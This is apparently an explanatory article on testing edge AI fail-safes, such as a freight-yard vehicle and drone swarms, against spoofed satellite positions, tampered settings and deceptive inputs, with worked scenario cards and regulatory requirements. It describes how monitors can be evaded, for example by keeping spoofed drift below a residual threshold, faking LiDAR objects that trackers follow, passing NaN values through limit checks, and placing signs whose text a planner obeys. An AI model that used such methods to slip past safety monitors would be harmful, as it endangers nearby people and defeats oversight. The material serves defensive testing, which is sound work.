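# Testing edge AI fail-safes against spoofed sensor data, malicious configuration changes and deceptive inputs

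## What edge AI is and how its safeguards are meant to work

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that makes inferences and decisions on or near the device where the data arises, without waiting for a distant server. Examples include drones, driverless vehicles, robots, industrial controllers, smart sensors, medical diagnostic devices and phones with built-in assistants. In guidance that took effect on 15 July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes edge AI as often hybrid, meaning that developers usually train the model centrally and the device decides locally while relying on the cloud for updates, coordination or support.

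Many such devices move, heat, dose or switch something in the physical world, so their designers surround the AI with safeguards. A safeguard is anything that protects against harm when something goes wrong, such as a check on stored files, a monitor, an alert, a simpler mode of operation or a physical stop. Most safeguards do little during normal operation, so it gives little evidence that they work. Testers get that evidence by attacking the system through its sensors, settings or the images and text it processes, and checking whether each safeguard responds before harm would occur.

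Running AI on a local device creates its own safety problems. The device is often in public, where a stranger can open it, copy its model or hold something in front of its camera. Its connection is intermittent, so protections that run in the cloud may be unavailable when needed, and patches for known weaknesses may arrive late. The device can also act before anyone intervenes. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (December 2025), the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners warn that where AI directly controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

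Spare computing power is also scarce on edge devices, and many defences need it. Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)*, describe a defence that cleans a manipulated image by adding noise and then removing it step by step. This often takes hundreds of steps, which is too slow for real-time use on a device. Their version uses fewer steps and a model more than 85% smaller, and it runs up to 60 times faster. Training on manipulated examples also makes a model harder to fool, but engineers lose much of that benefit when they compress the model to fit the device by storing its parameters as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. A good test result for the full-size model is therefore weak evidence of how the compressed copy will perform in the field.

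### A yard vehicle

A hypothetical vehicle carries goods around a freight yard. It drives at 3 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s², so it needs 3 / 1.5 = 2 s to stop and covers 3² / (2 × 1.5) = 3 m while stopping. There are 2 m of free space beside its path. It has satellite positioning, wheel sensors that measure how far it has rolled, and a camera. A stored setting, the obstacle-stop distance, makes it brake for anything within 5 m. Its planner, the software that chooses where to go next, can read signs.

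The 5 m consists of 3 m for braking and a 2 m margin. At full speed the vehicle covers that margin in about 0.67 s, so the brakes must take hold within that time after an obstacle comes within range.

### The chain of protection

The first safeguard is an integrity check that runs before the vehicle moves. It compares the stored files (the model, settings, rules and any prompts) with digital signatures or checksums and blocks any file that does not match. A good system repeats the check during operation. The check covers only stored files, so it does not examine live data from the camera or satellite receiver. It will also accept a dangerous setting if the person who made the change had a valid signing key.

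Once the vehicle is driving, a monitor checks the system's inputs, outputs or behaviour for signs that something is wrong. Many monitors use the residual, which is the difference between a sensor's reading and the reading the system predicted. Suppose the wheel sensors imply that the vehicle has rolled 3 m in the last second, but its satellite position has moved 4 m. The residual is 1 m, and whether the monitor raises an alarm depends on the threshold the designer chose. The detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the alarm.

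After an alarm, switching logic has to take control of the vehicle from the AI and later determine when to return it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between latched and unlatched systems. A latched system stays with the backup controller until a specified release condition holds, while an unlatched one returns to the main controller as soon as the system is back in a safe region. The choice matters more when the system is under attack, because an attacker who can start and stop the attack at will could make an unlatched system switch back and forth between its controllers.

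A fail-safe's alert goes to a person, but its other actions should not wait for that person to respond. Hobbs and colleagues recount how an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A cockpit voice warned the pilot and then commanded a pull-up, and the instructor radioed three times from another aircraft, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The alerts had worked, but the pilot would have died if they had been the only protection.

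The F-16 switched to a fallback, the simpler behaviour a system uses when it can no longer trust its main controller. For the yard vehicle, the fallback can be full braking. A fallback should end in a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm, such as a vehicle stopped clear of traffic. A design is fail-safe if it moves the system to a safe state when a part fails or can no longer be trusted. Detection, switching and fallback must all finish within the time budget, which is the time between the start of the attack and the harm it would cause. If an obstacle appears 5 m in front of the yard vehicle, braking takes up 3 m of that distance, which leaves the 0.67 s worked out above for detection and switching combined.

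Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, studied what happens after a self-driving car brings itself to a stop. European Union rules allow the car to leave that position only after its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed specification of how the car should return to driving, and no provision for removing a car from the road if its problem persists. Confirming that the cause is gone is harder after an attack than after a breakdown, because a spoofing transmitter may only have paused.

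### Machines that cannot simply stop

Rules for road vehicles call the end point of an emergency manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin stress that this means the least risky state available in the situation, which need not be a safe one. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) also distinguishes a minimal risk condition from a safe state, because a stopped vehicle may still pose an unacceptable risk. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre might itself cause a collision, for example if the vehicle brakes suddenly in front of a lorry.

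Some machines cannot safely stand still. Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle or a helicopter-like drone can come to rest, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs a safe circle to fly and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit. A walking robot can stop, but according to *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), cutting power to its motors is not enough; it must first reach a posture in which the remaining risk is bounded and acceptable. Engineers describe systems that must keep operating as fail-operational. The drones in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) respond to a failed flight computer by limiting their speed and returning to base.

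The difference affects what a test has to show. The yard vehicle can brake without position data, but a drone needs its position to fly home. If the attack fed the drone false positions, its fallback may depend on the same data that triggered it.

### Runtime assurance

Designers cannot currently prove that a large neural network will behave safely in every situation, so runtime assurance lets the network control the machine only while a separate mechanism determines that it is safe to continue. The best-known form, the Simplex architecture, has a high-performance but untrusted controller (here, the AI), a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches control between them.

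The idea predates deep learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories to be able to upgrade control software without shutting down. They invited audiences to insert any kind of bug into a program that was balancing an inverted pendulum, and the control did not get worse. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the modern version as separating capability from authority, so that the AI proposes actions but has only conditional authority to carry them out. The monitor can switch to the safe controller, which might brake, hover or slow down, or it can leave the AI in place and reject or modify individual commands, which is called shielding.

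A monitor that waits until something has gone wrong is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has hit nothing yet, and no controller can save it. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, all the states that violate no safety rule at this moment, from the smaller safe set, the states from which the system can go on obeying the rules. For a vehicle at distance d from an obstacle, with speed v and braking a, the first set requires only that d has not fallen below 0. The second requires

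d ≥ v² / (2a).

At the yard vehicle's full speed, the right-hand side is 3 m. The switch has to happen before the distance falls to 3 m, so the stored value of 5 m includes a margin for delay.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) contains a theorem that the system stays safe whatever the advanced controller outputs, provided that it starts with a permanently safe plan and that the module judging new plans accepts only permanently safe ones. According to the paper, safety alone is trivial to achieve because the module can reject every new plan. A yard vehicle, for example, could avoid collisions by never leaving its parking bay. The design must also leave a competent AI in control, so testers count needless stops as well as missed ones.

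*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a physical experiment with a setup similar to the yard vehicle's. The researchers built a Simplex system on a small rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s, and isolated the neural network from the safety software on the same computer. As the rover nears a wall, the safe controller caps its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, then stops it, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the network resumes control. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a stop within its 100 ms cycle. They also doubled the network's speed commands, as an intruder might. The rover still finished its course of about 20 m, with the safe controller reducing the commands whenever the rover came close to a wall. The researchers concede that this might not count as a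 proper cyber-attack. It also affected only the part of the system that the design already treats as untrusted.

False information on the trusted side is harder to guard against. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of resilience in machines that combine computing with physical processes, judges that Simplex does not address sensor spoofing or timing faults. On the rover, the monitor reads only a laser scanner, so nothing held in front of the camera can mislead it, but false laser readings would reach both the monitor and the network. Attacks on the monitor's own inputs therefore need separate tests. A second copy of the same software would not help much. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that copies share design faults and tend to fail together, which is a reason for the backup to use a different method or a different kind of sensor.

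### Faults, attacks and what is false

Bulusu defines a fault as a deviation in a signal, an error as the resulting deviation in the system's estimate of its own state, and a failure as a breach of a safety or mission requirement caused by the error. Bulusu treats attacks as deliberate faults. For testing, it is more useful to reserve "fault" for unintended deviations, because an attacker can choose when a deviation occurs and how large it is. If a monitor raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold τ, random sensor noise will sometimes trigger it, but an attacker who knows the system well can keep the shift at or below τ and go undetected. Passing a test with random noise is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will detect spoofing.

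The three attacks differ in what is false. In spoofing, someone feeds a sensor or its data path false readings that look genuine. If the satellite position places the yard vehicle to one side of its true location, the steering corrects for an offset that does not exist and uses up the 2 m of free space. In a malicious configuration change, the measurements are true but a setting is false. The Canadian Centre gives the example of someone raising a pressure alarm's threshold from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. On the yard vehicle, the equivalent is a stop distance shorter than the 3 m that the brakes need. With a deceptive input, the sensors and settings are correct, but the AI misinterprets what the sensors record. For example, the camera accurately records a printed pattern that the vision software takes for open road, or a sign with an instruction that the planner obeys when it should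 not.

We can use this division to predict which attacks each safeguard will miss. An integrity check can catch the altered setting, but not spoofing or deceptive signs, which change no files. Comparing the wheel sensors with the satellite position can expose a false position, but not a deceptive sign, because the camera's picture of the sign is accurate.

Some attacks are hard to classify. The Canadian Centre lists false map data, which could send a robot along an unsafe route, as a manipulation of inputs. But if the map is a file on the vehicle, altering it is a configuration change, which the integrity check should detect. If the map arrives as live data, falsifying it is more like spoofing. Classifying such a case by the safeguard that should have stopped it is more useful than debating what to call it. Other attacks combine types. According to Bulusu, the Stuxnet malware recorded 21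 seconds of normal readings from Iranian centrifuges and replayed them to the operators while it commanded the rotors to destructive speeds. Only a separate measurement of the machines themselves, such as their vibration, could have shown that the readings were false.

### What the Canadian guidance asks for

In its guidance, the Canadian Centre asks operators to run regular tests with spoofed sensor data, malicious configuration changes and deceptive inputs to confirm that safeguards, fail-safes and alerts work as intended. This advice appears in a passage on hardening models and control logic against tampering, alongside advice to sign files and verify the signatures before loading. The Centre presents the guidance as a practical baseline and says that operators of sensitive or critical systems may need additional measures.

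The Centre's guidance is firmer about protections that do not depend on the AI. Operators should find every point where the AI touches physical equipment, work out the worst outcome there, and confirm that a safe fallback works without the AI. Where there is none, the Centre wants independent hardware, such as an emergency stop or a valve that a spring pushes to its safe position when the control signal disappears. Kill switches must also work independently of the AI and be tested regularly. Local protections should keep working when the cloud is unreachable. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly advise returning to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails, and add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. Under that advice, a planner that reads signs may suggest a detour but should not control the brakes.

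The Canadian Centre also suggests that operators pick one real device and ask what it decides by itself, which inputs influence those decisions, what happens if it fails or someone compromises it, and what fallback remains when the AI has stopped or they no longer trust it. The yard vehicle decides its route and when to brake, using a satellite position, wheel sensors, a camera, a stored distance and the text on the signs it passes. Its worst failure is hitting a person at 3 m/s, and its fallback is the brakes. The guidance leaves the operator to decide how strong an attack the vehicle should withstand, how quickly the brakes must respond and how many trials would be convincing.

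## Designing a test scenario, from the harm to the pass criterion

A test scenario sets out one attack on one system, the response each safeguard should give, and the result that counts as a pass. Testers write it in six steps before the first run. They name the harm, trace it back to the decisions and inputs that could cause it, state what the attacker knows and can reach, choose where and how the attack enters the system, specify what each safeguard should do and by when, and set the pass criterion.

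### Working back from the harm

The harm should be a physical event, such as the yard vehicle hitting a person standing beside its path. Testers who start from the attack, such as a spoofed satellite position, may learn only that a receiver accepts false signals, not whether anyone would get hurt.

The vehicle could hit that person by leaving its path or by failing to brake. It would leave its path if its satellite position were wrong, or if a sign led the planner to choose another route. It would fail to brake if the vision software missed the person or if the stored stop distance were too short. The harm can therefore come from four inputs: the satellite position, the text on signs, the camera image and the stop distance. Each input needs its own scenario because different safeguards protect each one.

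The attacker's access limits which attacks to test. Someone outside the fence might falsify the satellite position but cannot open the vehicle, a maintenance contractor could change a setting, and any visitor could leave a sign against a wall. The attacker's knowledge matters as much. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, describe an attacker who can falsify the position of only one drone and cannot read or change messages between drones or add a drone to the group, but who knows the planned route, the location of an obstacle and the control algorithm. This description is exact enough for a reader to judge whether the results apply to a particular fleet. If testers assume the attacker knows too little, a safeguard may pass for that reason alone. An attacker who knows the monitor's threshold is a harder case and needs separate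 tests.

The injection point is where the test introduces the attack into the system. It can be the physical signal, the data leaving a sensor, or a stored file. Injecting the attack early tests more of the real system, while injecting it late is cheaper and easier to repeat. Yao and colleagues had no satellite transmitter, so they added 5 m or 10 m to the position reading inside a simulator, which bypassed any defence a real receiver might have.

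Testers also choose the size, onset and duration of the attack. A false position that jumps 2 m at once and one that drifts 2 m over four seconds end in the same error, but a monitor that detects only sudden jumps will catch only the first.

### Expected responses and the pass criterion

The scenario gives an expected response and a deadline for every safeguard in the chain. Sometimes the expected response is to do nothing. For example, the integrity check should not raise an alarm during a spoofing attack, and if it does, something else is wrong. Testers set the deadlines from the time budget. They take the time available before the harm occurs, subtract the time the fallback needs, and divide the rest between the switch and the monitor.

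Testers have to set the pass criterion before the run, because almost any result can look acceptable to someone who wants it to. Suppose the monitor raises its alarm too late, but the vehicle stops anyway because the camera happened to detect a fence. If the criterion scores each safeguard separately, the monitor fails even though the person was safe. The criterion should also define what makes a run invalid. For example, a run doesn't count as a pass if the false position never reached the vehicle's software, even if the vehicle drove on normally.

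DAM's *Adversarial Testing* documents this approach in a small robotics project, a layer of software that checks a robot's commands before they reach the hardware. The developers pair each threat with a rule that must always hold. One rule concerns readings that are not finite numbers. Computers represent an undefined result as "NaN" (not a number), and the test "is NaN greater than the limit?" comes out false, so a simple limit check lets the command through. Five of the project's checks had this flaw, and the developers changed them to treat such readings as violations. Another rule counts a check that crashes or runs out of time as a rejection, so that an attacker can't get past a safeguard by breaking it.

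### Choosing scenarios with an error propagation graph

Even a simple machine is open to more attacks than anyone can test, and many would have no effect. An attack can fool one part, such as an object detector, without changing what the whole system does. Testers call it component-level success when an attack fools the part, and system-level success when it changes the system's behavior. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones to find out how component-level success leads to system-level success. They present each attack as a System Error Propagation Graph.

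The graph has three kinds of node: the attack itself, an error in some part of the system, and a physical consequence such as a collision. A link between nodes has a condition that must hold for the error to pass along it, for example that the software gives the laser scanner more weight than the camera when it combines their data. Each node also has attributes that describe the quality of the error, three of which matter most here.

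| Attribute | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker cannot control the error | The error is aimed but uncertain | The attacker controls the error reliably |
| Continuity | It lasts for one frame of sensor data | It affects several frames, with gaps | It appears in every frame |
| Intensity | It looks like an ordinary fault, or like nothing | It is noticeable but has limited effect | It is far larger than ordinary faults |

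Other attributes record whether the target is moving, whether the error changes over time, and how far from the vehicle it appears. Rules keep the graphs consistent. For instance, an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames can have at most medium continuity. Object tracking can then raise the continuity to high, because a tracker is built to bridge short gaps.

Zhang and colleagues' worked example is an attack on LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. The attacker creates a false vehicle ahead of a self-driving car to make it brake hard for no reason. The false vehicle must first get through sensor fusion, where the software combines data from the scanner and the camera. If the camera shows an empty road and the software relies on the camera, the attack fails. Otherwise, the false vehicle can cause hard braking in two ways. It can appear so close that the planner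 must react at once, but this is difficult because modern scanners and detectors are hard to fool at less than 5 m. It can also appear at medium range and move, so that the tracker follows it, the prediction software extends its motion into the car's path, and the planner brakes for the predicted collision. This second method needs a false object that persists and moves over many frames, which Zhang and colleagues consider achievable with existing techniques.

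A tester who tried only the close object might conclude that the car is safe, when the test showed only that the attack is hard to carry out at that distance. The graph shows that testing should focus on the longer route, with the scanner, camera, tracker, prediction and planner all running.

Published research seldom meets that standard. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the review, researchers had evaluated only 4 under sensor fusion. The other 55 may still work on a complete vehicle, but their reported success rates are weak evidence that they do. Simplified test systems can mislead in other ways. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, includes the neural prediction software that earlier attacks exploited, but uses it only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Another published attack relies on wrong predictions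 about a parked car, but Apollo would make no prediction for a stationary car. Testers should therefore run the software the product ships with.

The graphs also suggest attacks that nobody had tried. Zhang and colleagues list 12 such attacks and demonstrate three of them on recorded driving data. In one, they delayed the scanner's data by one second, and the fused result missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. This attack needs little precision because the attacker doesn't have to make a particular false object appear. In another, they made the software label a car as a motorcycle for half a second, and the tracker discarded the car's history. These demonstrations show that the errors spread through the software, but not that an attacker could produce them on the road.

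The method depends on judgement. Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. Fifteen security researchers reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on every point. Only 53% approved of how the graphs treat uncertainty, so a graph can rank scenarios but doesn't give the probability that an attack will succeed. The method is quick enough to try, since 73% of the reviewers thought an expert could draw a graph for a familiar paper in under an hour.

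For the yard vehicle, one graph runs from a false satellite position to a position error, then to a steering error, and finally to a collision beside the path. The first link holds only if the vehicle gives more weight to the satellite position than to its wheel sensors, and the last only if someone is within the vehicle's reach. The attack needs an intensity low enough that the monitor does not detect it, and high continuity because the vehicle takes several seconds to drift out of its free space.

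### Control runs

If a vehicle stops safely during an attack, the safeguard may not be the reason. Comparing four kinds of run that are otherwise identical helps to show why it stopped.

With no attack and the safeguard on, the vehicle should complete its route. If it also stops in this run, then its stopping under attack is not evidence that it detected the attack. This run also measures how far the vehicle normally strays from its path and how often the monitor raises a false alarm.

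Another run uses an accidental fault of the same size as the attack. For example, satellite signals can bounce off stacked containers and make the reported position wander. If the monitor misses both the fault and the attack, it is too coarse for ordinary operation, and the problem is not specific to attacks. If it catches the fault but misses the attack, the attack got through because of its timing or shape, not its size. If it catches both, the safeguard works against errors of this size, but its alert to the operator should not be labelled as an attack, because the monitor cannot distinguish an attack from a fault.

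Running the attack with the safeguard off shows whether there is any harm to prevent. If the vehicle gives more weight to its wheel sensors than to its satellite position, for example, the attack might hardly move it off its path, and the safeguard would get credit for preventing harm that would not have occurred anyway. This is the most dangerous run, so testers do it in simulation or on empty ground. They switch off only the safeguard under test and leave the independent emergency stop connected.

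In the final run, testers carry out the attack with the safeguard on. If the vehicle comes to harm without the safeguard but stays safe with it, and nothing else differs, the safeguard prevented the harm. One pair of runs can mislead because sensors and surfaces vary, so testers repeat each kind of run and decide beforehand how many times.

Yao and colleagues carried out part of this programme. They first flew every simulated mission without an attack and saw no collisions, so they could attribute the later collisions to the false positions. They did not run a spoofing detector. They argue that detectors would miss the attack because most ignore errors below 10 m, which look like normal satellite positioning error. That is plausible, but they inferred it from how detectors are usually set, and a run with a detector switched on would test it directly. They also left wind and sensor noise out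 of the simulations, so they had no accidental fault to compare with the attack.

### Written by hand, combined or searched for

Most scenarios start as attacks that someone imagines and writes down. They are easy to explain and repeat, and they suit known flaws, but they cover only what their author thought of. DAM's developers run their handwritten scenarios automatically whenever someone changes the code, and a failure blocks the change. They plan to add a randomised search that runs at night and blocks nothing. This makes sense, because a random search can find an old flaw that has nothing to do with the latest change.

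Varying several factors together widens the coverage. If the yard vehicle's testers vary how fast the false position moves, its direction, the load and the road surface, with three values for each, testing every combination takes 3⁴ = 81 scenarios. A well-chosen set of nine pairs every value of each factor with every value of every other factor, so it will expose any failure that depends on only one or two factors. If a failure needs three particular values at once, such as a slow drift, a full load and a wet surface, the set would probably miss it, because it includes only 9 of the 27 possible combinations of those three factors.

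Automated search looks for the worst case directly by running a scenario, measuring how close it came to harm, and using the result to choose the next one. Yao and colleagues built two such programs for drone swarms, groups of drones that steer by one another's positions. The programs look for failures in which an attacker falsifies the position of a target drone, other drones adjust to keep the formation, and one of these, the victim, flies into an obstacle or another drone. The cause is hard to trace because the drone that crashes may not be the one under attack.

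Each test consists of a target and victim pair, a start time, a duration and a direction, left or right. The size of the false offset stays fixed. A longer attack can be less harmful than a shorter one. For example, with no attack, the victim might pass the obstacle on the left. A brief attack pulls it closer, a longer one causes a collision, and a still longer one pulls it so far across that it passes safely on the right.

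The second program, SwarmFuzzBinary, makes use of this. Let f(Δt) be the distance by which the victim clears the obstacle when the attack lasts for Δt, counted as negative on the left and positive on the right. If f is negative with no attack and positive with the longest one, and changes smoothly in between, some duration must give

f(Δt) = 0,

which is a collision. The program tries the midpoint, keeps the half of the range in which the sign changes, and repeats. Eight halvings narrow a 120-second mission to less than half a second. If the victim passes on the same side in both extreme cases, the program moves on to another pair of drones.

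Yao and colleagues tested two published control algorithms with swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones, running 100 missions for each setting. An attack succeeded if a victim drone crashed or stopped making progress. For the Vicsek algorithm, which prioritizes formation, SwarmFuzzBinary found a successful attack in 28% of missions with five drones and a 5 m offset, and in 94% with fifteen drones and a 10 m offset. For the Olfati-Saber algorithm, the range was 61% to 100%. Larger swarms were more vulnerable because their drones flew closer together.

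With five drones and a 10 m offset, the earlier program, SwarmFuzzGraph, found attacks on the Vicsek algorithm in 49% of missions, compared with 8% for random testing. Random testing would therefore have passed many vulnerable missions. But SwarmFuzzGraph found no attacks on Olfati-Saber, and by its own rule would have reported those missions as resilient. SwarmFuzzBinary then found attacks in most of them. SwarmFuzzGraph had ranked the drone pairs badly and overshot the dangerous durations. Finding an attack proves that the simulated system has a weakness, but a search may find none because it looked in the wrong places.

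Testers can use the three methods together. A search finds a failure, an engineer rewrites it as a fixed scenario, and that scenario then runs after every change to the system.

### What current rules require

Official texts, like the Canadian guidance, are much less specific than a test scenario. In non-binding guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC do advise industrial operators to test first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems that are not in production, and only then in live operation. They also advise operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI, establish a known good state for restoring the system, have specialists attack the AI regularly, and know what rates of missed and false alarms to expect.

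The European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding law and would probably cover the yard vehicle. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* confirms that it still applies from 20 January 2027. The requirements in its consolidated text (European Union, 2026) convert easily into pass criteria. The emergency stop must work at all times and in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. A machine in automatic mode may restart on its own after a stoppage only if this creates no hazard. Losing or regaining power or a network connection must not start the machine unexpectedly, change its settings dangerously or prevent it from stopping. A tester could cut the vehicle's connection during an attack, restore it ten seconds later, and check each of these points. The regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties,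 where the circumstances and risks call for it.

The EU's AI Act has the provisions closest to this subject. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to faults and to attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans, and the attacks it requires developers to address where appropriate include inputs designed to make a model err. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds the developer has defined beforehand, so writing the pass criterion after the run would be a legal problem for these systems as well as a scientific one.

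Neither article applies yet. An EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the amendment, these rules also no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that AI which only assists users or improves performance will not automatically count as high-risk if its failure endangers nobody. Software that decides when the yard vehicle brakes would not qualify for that exemption. The vehicle's manufacturer must meet the general machinery rules from January 2027 and the AI requirements by August 2028.

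Road vehicles have a separate regime, UN Regulation 155, which requires manufacturers to test whether a vehicle type's security measures work before it gets approval. Its list of threats includes false satellite messages and falsified settings for functions such as braking. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers commonly follow the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 to comply. Much like the procedure above, the standard's risk analysis starts with possible damage, works back to threats and attack paths, and rates how feasible each path is. A vehicle that never leaves a freight yard would normally fall outside Regulation 155, but its designers can still use the standard.

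### A scenario card for the yard vehicle

The card below covers a false satellite position that drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s. If the steering follows it without delay, the vehicle moves sideways at the same rate and uses up its 2 m of free space in 2 / 0.5 = 4 s, which is the time budget. Braking takes 2 s, so it must begin within 2 s of the start of the attack. The card allots 1.5 s of this to the monitor and 0.5 s to the switch.

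The vehicle is 1 m off its path when it brakes, and it rolls another 3 m before stopping. One-sixth of its motion is sideways (0.5 out of 3 m/s), which adds 0.5 m, so it should stop 1.5 m from its path, with 0.5 m to spare. This works only if the vehicle ignores the satellite position while braking, because the false position would otherwise keep steering it sideways.

The calculation also reveals a weakness in the monitor before anyone runs a test. During one second of the attack, the wheels roll 3 m, while the reported position moves √(3² − 0.5²) ≈ 2.96 m along the path. A monitor that compares only these distances gets a residual of about 4 cm and would almost certainly not raise an alarm. It also needs to compare the left and right wheels, which shows the direction of travel. The residual then grows by 0.5 m each second from the start of the attack, so an alarm within 1.5 s requires a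 threshold no higher than 0.75 m. The card assumes that the designers have added the wheel comparison.

| Item | Yard vehicle: sideways drift of the satellite position |
|---|---|
| Harm | The vehicle leaves its 2 m of free space and hits a person |
| Route to harm | False position, wrong steering correction, sideways movement |
| Attacker | Stands outside the fence and can falsify the satellite position; knows the route; cannot touch the vehicle or its files; does not know the monitor's threshold |
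| Injection point | Position data leaving the satellite receiver, so the receiver's own defences are outside the test |
| Starting conditions | Straight path, 3 m/s, dry surface, no people in the area, independent emergency stop connected |
| Attack | Sideways offset grows from zero at 0.5 m/s for 6 s, then disappears |
| Integrity check | Stays silent, because no file has changed |
| Monitor | Raises an alarm within 1.5 s of the start |
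| Switch | Applies the brakes within 2 s of the start |
| Alert | Reaches the operator within 2 s and reports an unreliable position; braking does not wait for a reply |
| Fallback | Holds the vehicle's heading, ignores the satellite position and reaches standstill within 4 s of the start |
| Release | The vehicle stays stopped after the offset disappears, until a person confirms that it may move |
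| Control: no attack | The vehicle completes the route without an alarm |
| Control: honest fault | The position wanders by up to the same 3 m; the vehicle stays within 1.5 m of its path, whether or not it stops |
| Control: monitor off | The vehicle crosses the 2 m limit about 4 s after the start; if it does not, the scenario needs redesigning |
| Number of runs | 30 of each kind |
| Invalid run | The log shows that the injected offset differed from the plan by more than 0.1 m; testers repeat the run and report it |
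| Pass criterion | In all 30 attack runs with the monitor on, every safeguard responds as listed and the vehicle stays within 1.5 m of its path; the no-attack and honest-fault runs also give the results listed |

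## Running the test in simulation, on the bench and in the field

Testers can run the scenario card in six settings, from a recording on an office computer to the working freight yard. The more realistic settings cost more per run and put more people at risk, so it makes sense to run thousands of cheap trials first and test only the important cases outdoors.

| Setting | What is real | What is modelled | Cost | What it cannot show |
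|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Sensor data and software | The attack, as an edit to the recording | Computer time | Anything that depends on the vehicle's response, including the fallback |
| Full software simulation | Software | Sensors, vehicle, surroundings and attack | Computer time, and the work of building and checking models | Hardware faults, and effects that nobody put into the model |
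| Hardware-in-the-loop | The device, its software and its timing | Sensor signals, vehicle and surroundings | A test bench and a simulator that keeps up with real time | How a real sensor reacts to the physical attack |
| Shielded chamber or cabled signal | The device, the sensor and the attack signal | Movement and surroundings; with a cable, also the antenna and the path through the air | Specialist equipment and chamber hire | Whether an attacker could reach a moving target from a distance |
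| Closed track | The whole vehicle and the physical attack | People and traffic, usually as dummies | Land, staff and damaged equipment, for a few runs a day | Cases too dangerous to stage, and other sites or weather |
| Live site | Everything except the attack, which testers weaken for safety | The full-strength attack | Lost working time and risk to bystanders | Dangerous attacks, and conditions that do not occur that day |

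### Why replay cannot test a fallback

Recorded sensor data does not change when the system brakes or turns. If the yard vehicle's software commands full braking during a replay, the recorded wheel speed stays at 3 m/s. In the 2 s that braking should take, the recorded vehicle travels 6 m, while a real one would travel 3 m and stop. The replay can show that the software sent the brake command, but not that the vehicle would have stopped in time.

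The problem affects any closed-loop system, which uses its sensor readings to keep correcting its behaviour. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these readings depend largely on the system's own earlier actions.

A monitor can even pass a replay test when it would fail on the road. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the satellite position is more than 1 m off the planned path. If testers add a sideways drift of 0.5 m/s to a recording, the alarm comes after 2 s. On the real vehicle, the steering keeps correcting the apparent error. The reported position stays close to the path while the vehicle moves away from it, so the alarm may never come. A monitor that compares the satellite position with wheel measurements avoids this problem because the difference between them grows at the same rate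 in the replay and on the real vehicle.

Replay is still the cheapest way to count false alarms over hundreds of hours of ordinary driving, or to compare two versions of the software on identical data. Testing the fallback requires at least a simulation in which braking changes the vehicle's position.

### On the bench

A hardware-in-the-loop test runs the real device while a simulator supplies its sensor signals and responds to its commands. The closed loop matters because testing one part alone can overstate or understate the effect of an attack. For example, sound at the right pitch can make a drone's motion sensor report movement that is not happening. According to Xiao and colleagues, closed-loop flight controllers are immune to most regular disturbances faster than 5 Hz, so the false reading may have no effect on the flight. A camera stabiliser, however, shakes the camera as it tries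 to correct for the false movement.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests usually supply sensor data directly instead of using the real sensor. To include the sensor, testers send it a physical signal in a shielded chamber or through a cable. A cable makes the attack easier. Xiao and colleagues found that electromagnetic interference sent through the air generally works only at short range, while interference that travels along a cable works from further away. If the vehicle fails a cabled test, testers still do not know whether an attacker outside the site could produce the same effect. A pass is more informative, but the test does not cover any defence in the antenna, because the cable bypasses it.

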